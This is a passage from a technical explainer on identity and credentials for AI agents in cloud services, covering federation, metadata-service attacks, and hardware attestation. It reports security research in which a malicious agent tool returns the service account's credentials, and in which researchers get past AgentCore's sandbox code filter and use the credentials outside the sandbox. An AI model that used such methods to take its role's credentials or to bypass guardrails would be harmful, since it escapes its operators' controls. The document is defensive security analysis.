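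Subjects aren't always easy to read. Microsoft warns that the subject in Google's tokens is the service account's long numeric ID, not its email address. A rule that uses the email address will fail safely, but an administrator reviewing a correct rule can't see at a glance which program it admits. Azure's tokens may contain several identifiers, and OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Microsoft Azure* advises choosing claims that pick out the exact identity.

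Even an exact rule doesn't help if someone starts a different program under the `invoice-agent` account. SPIRE has the same weakness, and Anthropic can't detect the substitution.

### Access to language models without an API key

Anthropic and OpenAI now accept federated identity. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) announced general availability for every Claude API endpoint on June 17. OpenAI supports federated identity for its API and, in beta, for its coding agent Codex. Both companies accept tokens from the large clouds, Kubernetes and GitHub Actions, as well as SPIFFE's JWT-SVIDs, so a company that already runs SPIRE can use the invoice agent's existing name.

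OpenAI also accepts certificates for its API. The agent presents its certificate to get an access token, then sends the token over a mutual TLS connection. That connection also requires an accepted certificate, so a stolen token alone isn't enough to use it.

Cloud platforms use their own identities to control access to the models they host. For example, an agent with its own identity on Google's service for running agents gets access to models by default, according to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*.

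Anthropic's *Authentication* notes that API keys and federation give the same access to the Claude API, and suggests keys for getting started quickly. If a company sets up federation but keeps its old key, the key still works. The company may go on using it by accident, because Anthropic's library uses an API key in an environment variable ahead of federation settings. Anthropic therefore tells customers to remove the variable, check that federation has taken over and then delete the key. Codex, by contrast, uses federation ahead of any stored key.

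An AI laboratory can also vouch for its agent to a customer. When Claude works in a company's chat channels, it can identify itself to the company's own systems with a token signed by Anthropic. Anthropic instructs administrators to check that the token's subject belongs to their organisation. An administrator who checked only the issuer might let in another customer's Claude.

### Machine, container or agent

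A federated identity is only as specific as the one that the platform issued in the first place:

| The identity belongs to | Who shares it | Effect of blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| A machine's role | Every program on the machine, and other machines with that role | Stops all of them |
| A container's service account | Every process in the container, and all copies under that account | Stops every copy of the program |
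| A deployed agent | All work that one deployment does | Stops that agent and leaves others running |

A careful operator can make the last two nearly equivalent by giving each agent its own service account. Kubernetes doesn't require this, and teams under pressure tend to reuse an account that already works. Kasselman and colleagues would require exactly one identifier for each agent, so agents couldn't share a machine's role.

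An agent on an engineer's laptop may have no separate identity. It uses the engineer's login, so Amazon's activity log can't show which of them deleted a file. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, points out that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex put a session number in the environment of the tools they start. If the company's identity provider adds this information to its signed tokens, a recent AWS feature can carry it into the log. The method relies on agents not hiding their activity, which Steele considers a fair assumption for ordinary agents. It would help an administrator trace a mistake, but a hostile program could leave the session number out.

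### What the cloud providers offer for agents

Google, Microsoft and Amazon now offer a separate identity for each agent. None covers every agent a company runs, because whether an agent gets its own identity depends on where and how the developer deploys it.

According to Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview*, each agent gets its own SPIFFE ID and a certificate that lasts 24 hours and renews automatically. Workloads don't share the identity by default, and developers can't create long-lived keys for it. No one can impersonate it either, unlike a Google Cloud service account, for which a user with the right permission can ordinarily obtain tokens.

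Google also binds the agent's access tokens to the agent's certificate. Developers can turn this protection off so that agents can share tokens, but Google strongly discourages it.

On Google's Agent Runtime, an agent runs under a service account unless the developer requests an agent identity when creating the deployment. Google derives the identity's name from the ID of the deployed resource. If the company deletes the invoice agent and deploys an identical one, the replacement has a new name and none of the old permissions. This keeps the replacement from inheriting access by accident, but the old grants stay in the company's policies until somebody removes them. All conversations and tasks within a deployment share the same name.

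Microsoft's *Agent identities* explains that an agent in Entra, Microsoft's identity system, has its own ID numbers but no password, key or certificate. A parent record called a blueprint holds the credentials and uses them to get tokens for its agents. Services that receive these tokens can tell the agents apart, but anyone who steals a blueprint's credential could request tokens for any agent under it.

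The blueprint can use a client secret, but that is a stored password and brings back the first-secret problem. It can instead use federation, in which a program on Azure gets a token from the metadata service for its managed identity (an identity that Azure manages for it), the blueprint presents that token to Entra, and Entra issues a token for the agent. Microsoft recommends managed identities or certificates in production. It also tells developers not to register agents as ordinary applications, because Entra would then not track them as agents or record a responsible sponsor. Entra issues tokens for an agent identity only in the tenant (a customer's own section of Entra) where the company created it.

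The older of Amazon's two overlapping products is part of AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents. According to AWS's *Understanding workload identities*, AgentCore automatically creates an identity for each agent deployed through it, and developers can create one by hand for an agent that runs elsewhere. The agent uses this identity mainly to reach credentials that AgentCore stores for outside services. To reach the company's own services, the agent still uses a role, which several agents can share.

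On December 1, 2026, Amazon announced a preview of identities for agents in IAM, the system that controls access across its cloud. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that every agent and sub-agent will get a verifiable identity with its own credentials. *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026) says the preview uses SPIFFE and compares a program's environment with a template before issuing credentials, much as SPIRE matches selectors. The preview works with Amazon's managed Kubernetes service and with AgentCore. Its tokens last up to an hour, and its certificates last 12 hours by default. Administrators can shorten the certificates' lifetime to one hour, SPIRE's default.

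When KBY Technologies examined the announcement, Amazon had not explained how the new identities would relate to the roles customers already use. If an agent gets its own identity but keeps a broad role shared with other programs, the log will show more clearly which program acted, but the agent will have the same permissions as before.

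## How have metadata services been attacked, and what fixed them?

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, copied data on more than 100 million people from Capital One, an American bank that kept credit card applications in Amazon's cloud. According to the FBI's criminal complaint, a misconfigured firewall let Thompson's commands reach a server in the bank's account. Thompson obtained temporary credentials for the firewall's role, used them to list more than 700 storage folders and copied data from some of them.

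A jury convicted Thompson in 2022 of wire fraud and unauthorised computer access. The federal regulator of national banks had already fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud. Responsibility for the underlying weakness was less clear. Amazon wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that the bank had misconfigured its firewall and had probably given the role broader permissions than it intended. Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren then asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon, arguing that its competitors had dealt with this kind of attack years earlier.

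### Forged requests

Amazon believed that Thompson had used server-side request forgery, or SSRF, in which an attacker tricks a server into making a network request that the attacker couldn't make directly. Suppose the invoice agent has a tool that opens links in invoices to download delivery notes. A dishonest supplier sends an invoice that links to the metadata service, the local address where a cloud machine's software gets its credentials. The supplier can't reach that address from outside, but the tool can because it runs on the agent's machine. If the agent then quotes the downloaded text in its reply, the supplier receives the credentials for the agent's role.

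The first version of Amazon's metadata service returned credentials in response to a single plain request, the same kind a browser makes to open a page. Almost any program that fetches links could therefore be tricked into sending it.

Amazon introduced a second version of its metadata service in November 2019. Software must first send a different kind of request, one normally used to send data to a server, to get a session token. It must then include this token in a header, a labelled field that accompanies a web request, each time it asks for credentials. According to AWS's *IMDSv2*, a token can last from one second to six hours. Many SSRF flaws let the attacker choose only the address of a request, not its type or headers. With such a flaw, the dishonest supplier could still make the tool contact the metadata service, but the tool would get no credentials because it would have no session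 token.

Amazon added two protections against misconfigured firewalls and proxies. First, the service refuses to issue a token if the request contains a header that proxies commonly add to forwarded traffic. Second, customers can set a hop limit on the reply that contains the token. The limit is a counter in each packet that every router reduces by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. With a limit of one, the reply can reach software on the machine itself but go no further.

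A container often has its own network inside the machine, which counts as another hop. Amazon Linux 2023, Amazon's operating system for cloud machines, therefore sets the hop limit to two by default. This lets a container get a session token and use it to get the credentials for the whole machine's role.

The second version protects a machine only if the customer requires it. According to AWS's *httpTokens*, a machine set to "optional" still gives credentials to software that sends no token, so an attacker can use the old method. Setting it to "required" blocks that method. A company can make "required" the default for its whole account, but AWS's *Configure instance metadata options for new instances* warns that this doesn't change existing machines. The company has to find and change those individually.

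### Code that already runs on the machine

The second version of Amazon's metadata service still doesn't check which program is making a request, so a program on the machine that can write its own requests can get a session token and use it, just as Amazon's own library does. Google and Microsoft require a special header on requests to their metadata services. This also stops many forged requests, but a program on the machine can add the header too.

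If the invoice agent can only open links, the second version will probably protect its credentials. If it can also run code or use a terminal, an attacker can steal them by getting it to run a short program. In 2026, several security companies showed how much an attacker could reach this way on Google's and Amazon's services for running agents.

### Google's Vertex AI

Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI systems, includes Agent Engine, which runs agents that customers write. Unless the customer chose another account, these agents ran under a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages so that its service can work in the customer's project.

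*Double Agent*, by Shparaga and Hasson of the security company XM Cyber (January 2026), describes two ways a user with few permissions could take over such an account. In the first, the user had permission to update an existing agent but no access to the project's data. The user added hostile code to one of the agent's tools, a currency converter. When somebody next used the converter, the code ran on Google's machine and could get the service agent's credentials from the metadata service. With these the user could read every chat session, the agents' stored memories and the files in the project's storage.

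The second case involved Ray, a library for spreading machine-learning work over many computers. A user with the "Vertex AI Viewer" role, which is meant to be read-only, could open a link in Google's web console and get a terminal with full control of the main machine in a Ray cluster. From there they could obtain another service agent's token, which let them read and write stored files and database tables but not change permissions.

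Google told the researchers that the services were "working as intended". It passed the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed, and as of January both configurations were still the default. Shparaga and Hasson advised customers to restrict who can update agents and to check who has the Viewer role.

In March, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Double Agents*, a study of the same service. The researchers wrote a malicious agent and deployed it themselves. Whenever anyone called the agent, one of its tools fetched the service agent's credentials and returned them. With these, the researchers could read all the files in the customer project's storage.

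The credentials also let the researchers download container images from private Google repositories that an ordinary customer account could not open, and list other images they hadn't known about. A file from the deployment named internal Google projects and a restricted storage area, but the researchers were denied access when they tried to open that area. Google confirmed that the service agent could not alter Google's production images, so an attacker could not have used this access to plant code in other customers' agents.

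Unit 42 demonstrated the attack with an agent that was malicious from the start, but some press accounts misreported this. Security Point Break (2026) wrote that a malicious user could simply prompt an agent on the platform into stealing the data. In the attack Unit 42 demonstrated, an attacker would need permission to deploy an agent, or would have to persuade a developer to deploy one for them. The researchers consider the second route realistic because developers often share ready-made agents, and a malicious one can look like a useful tool. Prompt injection might achieve the same against a benign agent that can run code, but Unit 42 didn't test that.

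The agent's token had scopes (limits on which services a token may be used with) that covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers couldn't narrow them. Unit 42 calls the broad scopes a structural weakness but did not use them to read any mail. The agent also needed separate permission to open anyone's mail or files, and by default it had none.

Google rewrote its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and what they can do. It also advised customers to replace the default service agent with a dedicated account that has only the permissions the agent needs. Google has since changed the deployment process, so the researchers' original code may no longer work. However, Unit 42 doesn't claim the change removed the broad permissions.

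### Amazon's AgentCore

AgentCore normally gives each session its own small virtual machine and destroys it afterwards. This separates customers and users from each other. Each virtual machine has its own metadata service, which supplies credentials for the role the customer chose for the agent.

Amazon had introduced session tokens for ordinary cloud machines six years earlier, but AgentCore did not require them when it launched. In November 2025 Unit 42 reported to Amazon that one plain request was enough to get an agent's credentials. An agent with an ordinary SSRF flaw could therefore have leaked them to an outsider, as in the Capital One breach. On February 14, 2026, Amazon began launching newly deployed agents with only the second version of the metadata service, which requires session tokens. It also let customers switch off the first version on older agents. AgentCore's browser and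 code interpreter, which agents use as tools, began to accept the second version on the same date, but in accounts that had already used AgentCore they still accepted both versions by default.

So customers still have to deal with older agents themselves. Trend Micro's automated checks include a rule, *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore Runtime*, that rates the old setting as a medium risk.

For the code interpreter, Unit 42 did not consider the missing token a vulnerability in itself. The interpreter exists to run whatever code it receives, and that code can get a session token. Sonrai Security, which sells tools for controlling cloud permissions, had already explained in *AWS AgentCore* that a customer can create a custom interpreter with its own role. Anyone who is allowed to send code to that interpreter can use all its permissions, even if their own account has almost none.

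Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* tested whether a sandbox would prevent this. In its documentation, Amazon promised "complete isolation with no external network access" for sandboxed interpreters, but an interpreter could still get its role's credentials from the metadata service inside its own virtual machine. The researchers easily got past AgentCore's check, which rejected some code that mentioned the service. The sandbox restricted the code's network connections but not where the credentials would work, so the researchers printed the credentials as the interpreter's output, copied them to their own computer and used them there to contact Amazon services that the sandbox could not reach.

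Amazon replied that access to the metadata service was expected behaviour and that customers are responsible for giving interpreters suitable roles. It did add a documentation page explaining that code in a sandbox can read the role's credentials.

BeyondTrust, which sells software for managing privileged accounts, later found the same weakness in four parts of AgentCore. Its *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* focuses on a function that runs commands directly in an agent's virtual machine. Amazon added the function in March 2026 to let developers run tests and builds without going through the language model. The commands run alongside the agent, with full control of the machine. A user who has only the permission to use this function can therefore read the agent's credentials without sending the model a prompt, which bypasses any safety checks on prompts. The change Amazon had made in February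 did not stop the researchers' commands, because they requested a session token first.

| Part of AgentCore | Must it have a role? | What the customer's logs show about the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime, which hosts agents | Yes | The text of each command, recorded automatically |
| Harness, a ready-made agent loop | Yes | The text of each command, recorded automatically |
| Code interpreter | No | The submitted code, if the customer turns this on |
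| Custom browser | No | That a session took place, but not what happened in it |

Amazon's main activity log, CloudTrail, records none of these calls by default. Customers can turn on extra logging that shows who made a call and when. If a thief then uses the stolen credentials elsewhere, those actions appear in the log under the agent's role. Sonrai Security points out that the actions can look like the agent's normal work, such as reading a stored file.

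BeyondTrust does not report a reply from Amazon. According to AWS's current *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, any code or person inside the virtual machine can get the role's credentials, and customers should choose the role's permissions with this in mind.

Many customers let a tool choose their agents' permissions. Unit 42 examined the AgentCore starter toolkit, which sets up an agent with a few commands and creates its role automatically. The role gave access to resources across the whole account. An attacker who took over one agent could send code to every interpreter, start other agents and download container images, including those of unrelated programs. The attacker could also read or change another agent's memory if they knew its ID, and Unit 42 found such an ID in a downloaded image.

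Amazon told the researchers that these roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. Its current guidance repeats the warning for roles created by the newer AgentCore command-line tool. If the company in the running example had set up its invoice agent this way, a flaw in its holiday-booking agent could have exposed the invoice agent's memory and code.

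### A vulnerability or the customer's duty?

Amazon and Google can reasonably argue that much of this behaviour is intended. A program can't use a role without its credentials, and the provider can't know which of the customer's programs should have them, or whether a particular agent should read the invoice archive. Changing a permission that existing agents depend on could also break them. AWS makes customers responsible for deciding who may call an agent and checking what those callers send. It takes responsibility for keeping the virtual machines separate, and neither Sonrai Security nor BeyondTrust reports breaking out of one.

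This argument is most convincing for AgentCore's interpreters, because the customer chooses an interpreter's role, if any, and decides who may run code there. If an interpreter can read the payroll files, it isn't surprising that people who control its code can too.

It is less convincing when the customer never made the choice. Google created the service agents in Vertex AI and decided their default permissions. An administrator who assigns a role called "Viewer" has no reason to expect it to include full control of a machine. No customer could have configured Google's private repositories, so access to them was not the customer's responsibility. Amazon changed AgentCore itself when it learned of the missing session token, although a customer could in principle have avoided SSRF flaws by writing better code.

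Documentation also helps only the customers who read it. Amazon and Google both clarified theirs after researchers reported problems, which suggests that the risk was hard for customers to understand before. The researchers have a commercial interest, since all four companies sell products or services for finding or managing such risks, and names like "Agent God Mode", Unit 42's term for the starter toolkit's permissions, attract attention. But the providers did not dispute that the access existed, and disagreed with the researchers mainly about who should prevent it.

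Amazon says an agent's role should have no more permissions than the people and programs that can call the agent. If the callers could already read every file the agent can read, they would gain nothing by stealing its credentials.

But many agents are useful because they fail this test. A clerk may be allowed to ask the invoice agent to pay an approved invoice, but not to send money directly. The agent can send money, and its code is supposed to check the purchase order first. A clerk who can run commands on the agent's machine can take its credentials and skip the check. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. When an agent has more authority than the people who call it, the company has to treat permission to call it and permission to run code on its machine as separate.

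### What each remedy stops

| Remedy | What it stops | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring the second version | Most forged requests | Theft by code on the machine |
| Blocking the metadata service | Theft of credentials from it | Theft of any keys stored elsewhere |
| A separate role for each agent | Use of one agent's role to reach another's data | Misuse of the agent's own permissions |
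| Narrower defaults | Access that the customer never chose to give | Misuse of the permissions the agent needs |
| Network limits on credentials | Use of stolen credentials elsewhere | Misuse from the agent's own machine |
| Limits on who can run or change code | Theft by people who should only use the agent | Theft by someone who manipulates the agent |

Blocking the metadata service is the most complete fix, but it also stops the agent from using its role. On ordinary Amazon machines the service is on by default, according to AWS's *InstanceMetadataOptionsRequest*, and customers can switch it off. In AgentCore, a customer can create an interpreter or browser without a role, which leaves no credentials to steal. If the invoice agent uses an interpreter only to add up amounts, the interpreter doesn't need a role. AgentCore's check on submitted code was much weaker, because it looked for certain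 text and left the connection to the service open.

If an interpreter does need cloud data, Sonrai Security recommends putting a small program with fixed functions between the interpreter and the data. That program could, for example, look up one purchase order but not list the whole database. It would hold the credentials itself, as a credential broker does.

Giving each agent a role that covered only its own resources would have prevented most of the access between agents that the starter toolkit allowed. Separate roles work only if the agents also run on separate machines. Since August 2026 AgentCore has offered an option called Instances, which lets several agents share one larger machine in the customer's account. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* warns that any code on that machine can read every agent's credentials. If the invoice agent shared an instance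 with a holiday-booking agent, each could read the other's credentials even if they had different roles.

A role used by only one agent may still be too broad for a single task. AWS explains that an AgentCore role applies to everything the agent does, and suggests that the agent request narrower temporary credentials for particular operations. This can limit the damage from a mistake, but hostile code on the machine can still read the original credentials. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a feature, added in October 2026, that can restrict each session to its own data even when sessions share a role. It works only on the newer version of the platform.

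Narrower default permissions protect customers who never look at the settings. By default, Google's newer agent identities give an agent access to models and to its own logs, metrics, sessions, memories and sandboxes. They don't give it access to all the files in the project, which the old service agent could read. But developers on Google's Agent Runtime still have to request an agent identity, so the safer default doesn't yet apply to everyone.

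Network limits restrict where stolen credentials can be used. A company can add a condition to a role so that Amazon rejects the role's credentials unless the request comes from the company's private network. The credentials that Sonrai's researchers copied to their own computer would have been useless there. The agent must also run inside that network, which administrators have been able to require for AgentCore since January 2026. Google binds tokens to an agent's certificate for a similar purpose. However, an attacker who controls the agent's machine can send requests from inside the network, so the condition doesn't stop them from reading the invoice archive and sending out what they find by another route.

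The remaining risk comes from people who can run code in the agent's environment. BeyondTrust recommends denying the command permission across the organisation, except to a short list of approved accounts. It warns that Amazon's ready-made "full access" policy for AgentCore includes this permission. Amazon has since added interactive terminals, which use a separate permission, so a company that blocks only the command permission could leave terminal access open. In November 2026, Amazon began letting companies set organisation-wide limits on their AgentCore resources, including for requests from outside the organisation.

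## What does attestation by hardware add?

SPIRE identifies the invoice agent by querying the kernel of the machine it runs on, and cloud platforms identify it from their own records. Both methods rely on software that somebody else controls. An administrator, or an intruder with administrator access, can alter the kernel so that it reports a hostile program as the invoice agent. On a rented server, the cloud operator also controls the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. The hypervisor can normally read and change the memory of every virtual machine, including the memory where the invoice agent's private key is held.

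Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, points out that when an agent's software signs the log of the agent's actions, the signature proves only that the software held the signing key. The log can be complete and correctly signed even if the operator has swapped the model or disabled a safety filter. Better evidence has to come from something the operator can't rewrite, such as a chip with a signing key that its software can't read.

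### Attester, verifier and relying party

The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides attestation among three roles. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares that evidence with approved values. The relying party uses the verifier's result to decide what to allow. In the running example, the invoice agent's machine is the attester, the company runs a verifier, and the payment service is the relying party.

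The payment service can get the verifier's result in two ways. In the "passport" model, the invoice agent gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to the payment service. In the "background-check" model, the agent sends its evidence to the payment service, which forwards it to the verifier. Either way, the payment service needs to trust only the verifier and doesn't have to understand every chip maker's format.

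RFC 9334 is informational and doesn't define a protocol, so two products can follow it and still be incompatible. It also lets one organisation fill several roles, but if the agent's operator also runs the verifier, the check gives outsiders little protection against that operator.

### From a measurement to a credential

The passport model can replace the first secret as follows:

1. Before the invoice agent's program starts, the layer beneath it computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte does. This hash is the measurement.
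2. The program starts in a protected area and generates a key pair there. The private key never leaves.
3. The verifier sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement, the challenge and a fingerprint of the new public key.
5. The verifier checks the signature using the manufacturer's certificates, and checks that the challenge is the one it sent and that the measurement is on its approved list.
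6. If everything matches, the company's identity service issues a short-lived credential that works only with the new private key.

The challenge prevents replay, as it does in an ordinary signed login. If an attacker records a genuine report and later alters the invoice agent, the old report still shows an approved measurement but contains the wrong challenge. The fingerprint of the public key prevents an attacker who forwards the challenge to an unaltered machine from using that machine's report to get a credential for the attacker's own key.

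Sokolov tested the replay check on a software emulation of a security chip. The verifier accepted a fresh report, flagged one in which the model's measurement had changed, and rejected an old report sent in answer to a new challenge. The test used a stand-in value in place of a real model. It shows that the procedure works but not that any real chip is secure.

A fresh signature can also cover old measurements. Birkholz and colleagues note that a machine may have recorded its measurements at start-up, long before it signed them, and that its state can change just after it signs. A company can limit this risk by repeating the check whenever the agent renews its credential.

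Hardware attestation moves the first secret to the factory. Nobody has to give the invoice agent a secret, but the chip needs a signing key. The manufacturer must either put that key on the chip or certify one that the chip generated. If the factory installs the key, it needs other keys to protect it on the way to the chip, and somebody has to deliver those securely too, a problem that Birkholz and colleagues call recursive.

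### Security chips and trusted execution environments

The best-known security chip is the TPM, which a machine can also use to identify itself to SPIRE. Besides holding keys, it has registers that record what the machine has loaded. Software can't set a register to a value of its choice. It can only add a measurement, which the chip combines with the existing contents:

`new value = hash(old value, measurement)`

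The final value depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded. The machine's built-in firmware measures the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader measures the kernel, and the kernel can measure the invoice agent. If somebody has replaced the kernel on disk, the register's final value will differ from the expected one.

However, the TPM relies on each layer to measure the next one and doesn't inspect anything itself. An intruder who takes over an approved kernel after start-up can read the agent's memory and submit false measurements for anything that starts later.

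A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. In a typical server TEE, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine and keeps the hypervisor out. It also measures the software that the virtual machine starts with.

| | Security chip | TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the measurement | Each layer of software measures the next | The processor or its firmware measures the initial contents |
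| Who can read the agent's memory | The machine's administrator and the hypervisor | Only software inside, if the hardware works as intended |
| How an intruder could use the agent's key | By controlling the machine's kernel | By running code inside the TEE |

Some TEEs still require the customer to trust the cloud provider. With Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, for example, Amazon's hypervisor supplies both the isolation and the measurement. A TEE also doesn't protect the agent from other code running inside it. The commands that BeyondTrust ran in AgentCore would also work inside a TEE if the customer left that function available there.

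*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes turning these differences into levels that a service can use in its rules. Keys in ordinary software rank lowest, keys in a security chip rank third of four, and a TEE that also isolates and measures the agent ranks highest. The payment service could then accept small payments from agents at any level but require a TEE for large ones. Ganesan has not yet built the full system.

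Identity standards are starting to allow for evidence from hardware attestation. Kasselman and colleagues' AIMS draft lists it among the signals that can determine whether an agent gets a credential and how long the credential lasts, but doesn't require it. A separate IETF draft (2026) addresses a problem specific to TEEs. Normally a helper on the machine collects evidence for all the programs there, but a program in a TEE may have no reason to trust that machine. Under the draft, the program would get its credential only after passing remote attestation.

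### What can be measured in an agent

A measurement can cover any file that is present when the agent starts:

| Part of the invoice agent | What the measurement can cover | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The code and its libraries | Code that the agent downloads or writes later |
| Settings | Files loaded at start-up | Values that the agent fetches later |
| Prompt files | The standing instructions | Invoices, emails and users' requests |
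| Tool descriptions | The text shown to the model | How a tool on another server behaves |
| Model weights | The model file, if the company runs the model | The model, if another company runs it |

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype called Omega that covers much of this list. Omega runs on AMD processors and Nvidia H100 graphics chips, both of which can produce attestation reports. It measures the agent's code, its policies, the model and any adapters (small files that adjust a model's behaviour). It can then sign a report that ties a particular request and result to those measurements.

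Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Inputs and outputs added about 0.2 seconds. The system can reuse most of these results, so the delay would hardly matter for an agent that runs all day, but it might for one that starts for a single invoice. The researchers tested the prototype without trusted boot (the measured start-up sequence) or the hardware barrier meant to separate agents from the platform. They also proved properties of the attestation procedure mathematically, assuming that the hardware works correctly.

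Approved values are harder to maintain than to check. Correcting one typing error in the invoice agent's prompt changes its hash, so somebody must review and approve the new version. The verifier also has to know what an approved hash stands for, which is difficult if the bank wants to check the company's agent but the company won't show its code. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes having an auditor inspect the code privately and sign a statement about its hash. The bank then compares that hash with the one in the TEE's report, and relies on the auditor's judgement of the code.

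### Models elsewhere and instructions that arrive later

Most companies don't run the language model themselves. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put an agent in a Nitro Enclave but had it call GPT-5.1, which ran outside. Their measured program can check that it is connected to the genuine provider, but it can't show which model answered or whether the provider had changed that model.

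*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) notes that hosted models usually come without TEE evidence and suggests rerunning the declared model on the recorded input and comparing the outputs. But language models often generate text partly at random, so the outputs may differ even if the provider is honest. Sokolov explains that recording the state of the random number generator helps only if the rest of the computation is also fixed, because parallel processors can round numbers differently between runs.

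Instructions that arrive after start-up leave a similar gap. In the system that Jin and colleagues built, the measurement covers a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's inputs and outputs. The developer's agent loads afterwards and stays private. In separate tests, the researchers altered the guardrail's code, the attestation report and the agent's response, and verification caught every change. But an agent that can run commands inside the enclave could bypass the guardrail, so the researchers suggest letting developers add only prompts.

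A guardrail can also run exactly as promised and still make mistakes. One that the researchers used to detect unsafe content found only 54% of the unsafe examples, so they warn against advertising the system as proof of safety.

The measurement can show that the invoice agent started with the approved prompt. A supplier's invoice arrives later, so nobody could have approved its hash in advance. The agent can include the invoice's hash in a signed report, which would help an investigator establish afterwards what the agent read but wouldn't show that the contents were harmless. An attested agent can also acquire new tools after the check unless the measured program prevents it.

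### A token tied to a measurement

An ordinary access token doesn't show whether the program using it is still the approved one. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) proposes tying each token to the measurement of the trusted execution environment (TEE) that received it. The invoice agent would identify itself with a SPIFFE certificate and exchange it for a short-lived token that permits one class of action, such as paying approved invoices. A hostile program elsewhere on the host should then not be able to reuse the token.

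Checking the hardware before every action would be slow, since Sharma puts each remote attestation at 200 milliseconds or more. EHV would instead check it once per period, which is 60 seconds in the paper's healthcare example. If the agent couldn't reach the attestation service when the period ended, the system would block all its actions, so an attacker could stop the agent by cutting its network connection.

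So far Sharma has tested only a small mathematical model of the rules for permitting actions. A program explored its 324 distinct states and found none in which the rules allowed a forbidden action. The model's variables represent the policy, the proposed action, the network, the decision and the grammar that restricts the language model's output, but not a token or a TEE measurement, so the result doesn't show whether the binding works. Sharma also reports no measurements on real hardware, and the paper's figure of less than a millisecond per check is a target.

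The measurement can't protect a token by itself, because it isn't secret and anyone who sees a report can copy it. The payment service would also need proof that the sender holds a private key that exists only inside the attested TEE.

### How researchers have broken server TEEs

Since October 2025, academic researchers have published a series of attacks on the TEEs in Intel and AMD server processors. The Hacker News (2025), Tom's Hardware and The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* describe the main ones:

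| Attack | Access needed | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical access and control of the operating system | Secrecy of memory and of the keys that sign reports, on Intel and AMD |
| StackWarp (January 2026) | Control of the host's software | Integrity of the program running inside, on AMD |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Control of the host's software | Secrecy and integrity of memory, and honesty of reports, on AMD |
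| DDRop (September 2026) | Control of the server's software and brief physical access | Freshness of memory, on Intel and AMD |
| Skyfall (November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor | Secrecy of memory, on AMD |
| Mior (November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (start-up firmware) | Secrecy and integrity of memory, and honesty of reports, on AMD |

The physical attacks place a small device between the processor and its memory. The equipment for TEE.fail costs less than $1,000, and the device for DDRop less than $200. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail takes about three minutes. DDRop makes the processor accept old data as current, because the encryption keeps the data in memory secret but doesn't guarantee that it is up to date.

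Forged reports are the most serious result for identity. With a stolen signing key, an attacker can claim that the approved invoice agent is running in a genuine TEE when a different program is running with no protection. Even a perfectly designed verifier would accept the forged report. TEE.fail also used stolen keys to defeat the attestation of Nvidia's graphics chips, which relies on the processor's TEE.

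Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail, but SC Media reports that neither intends to issue a fix. AMD also published an advisory for StackWarp and, according to SecurityWeek, rated it low severity. That rating is hard to reconcile with SEV-SNP's purpose, which is to protect customers from someone who controls the host. For Mior and Skyfall, AMD lists processor updates dated August 12, three months before the researchers published. It planned to give server makers further firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, which customers must then get from their server maker.

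Hardware makers don't promise to prevent every leak. TDXRay traced which parts of memory a protected virtual machine used. This can reveal information even when the contents are encrypted. In its own statement, titled *TDXRay*, AMD described such techniques as already known and outside the threats that SEV-SNP is designed to stop. It advised developers to write software whose memory use doesn't depend on secrets.

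A verifier can reduce the risk by refusing machines that lack current updates, and by accepting only particular machines instead of any machine with a genuine chip from the manufacturer. Birkholz and colleagues recognise this second option because someone who physically possesses a device can attack it in more ways. A company might accept reports from servers in its own locked data centre but reject reports from the same processor model in a stranger's office.

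### When the evidence is worth its cost

The added expense and slowdown depend on what the company would otherwise use. According to Sharma, a machine with a TEE costs 10–20% more than a standard machine of equal power. Jin and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 34%. Their machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a basic one, mainly because the enclave had to keep all its software in memory. In Omega's tests, each step of an agent's work took on average 7% longer than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers. The company must also review every release and install firmware updates promptly.

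A security chip is usually worth using if the server already has one. It makes the agent's key hard to copy and can reveal an altered start-up sequence, and the agent's program needs little or no change.

A TEE is harder to justify for an invoice agent on the company's own servers. If the company trusts its administrators, it is more likely to lose money through forged invoices and excessive permissions, which a TEE doesn't address. A limit on payments to new accounts would probably prevent more losses for less money.

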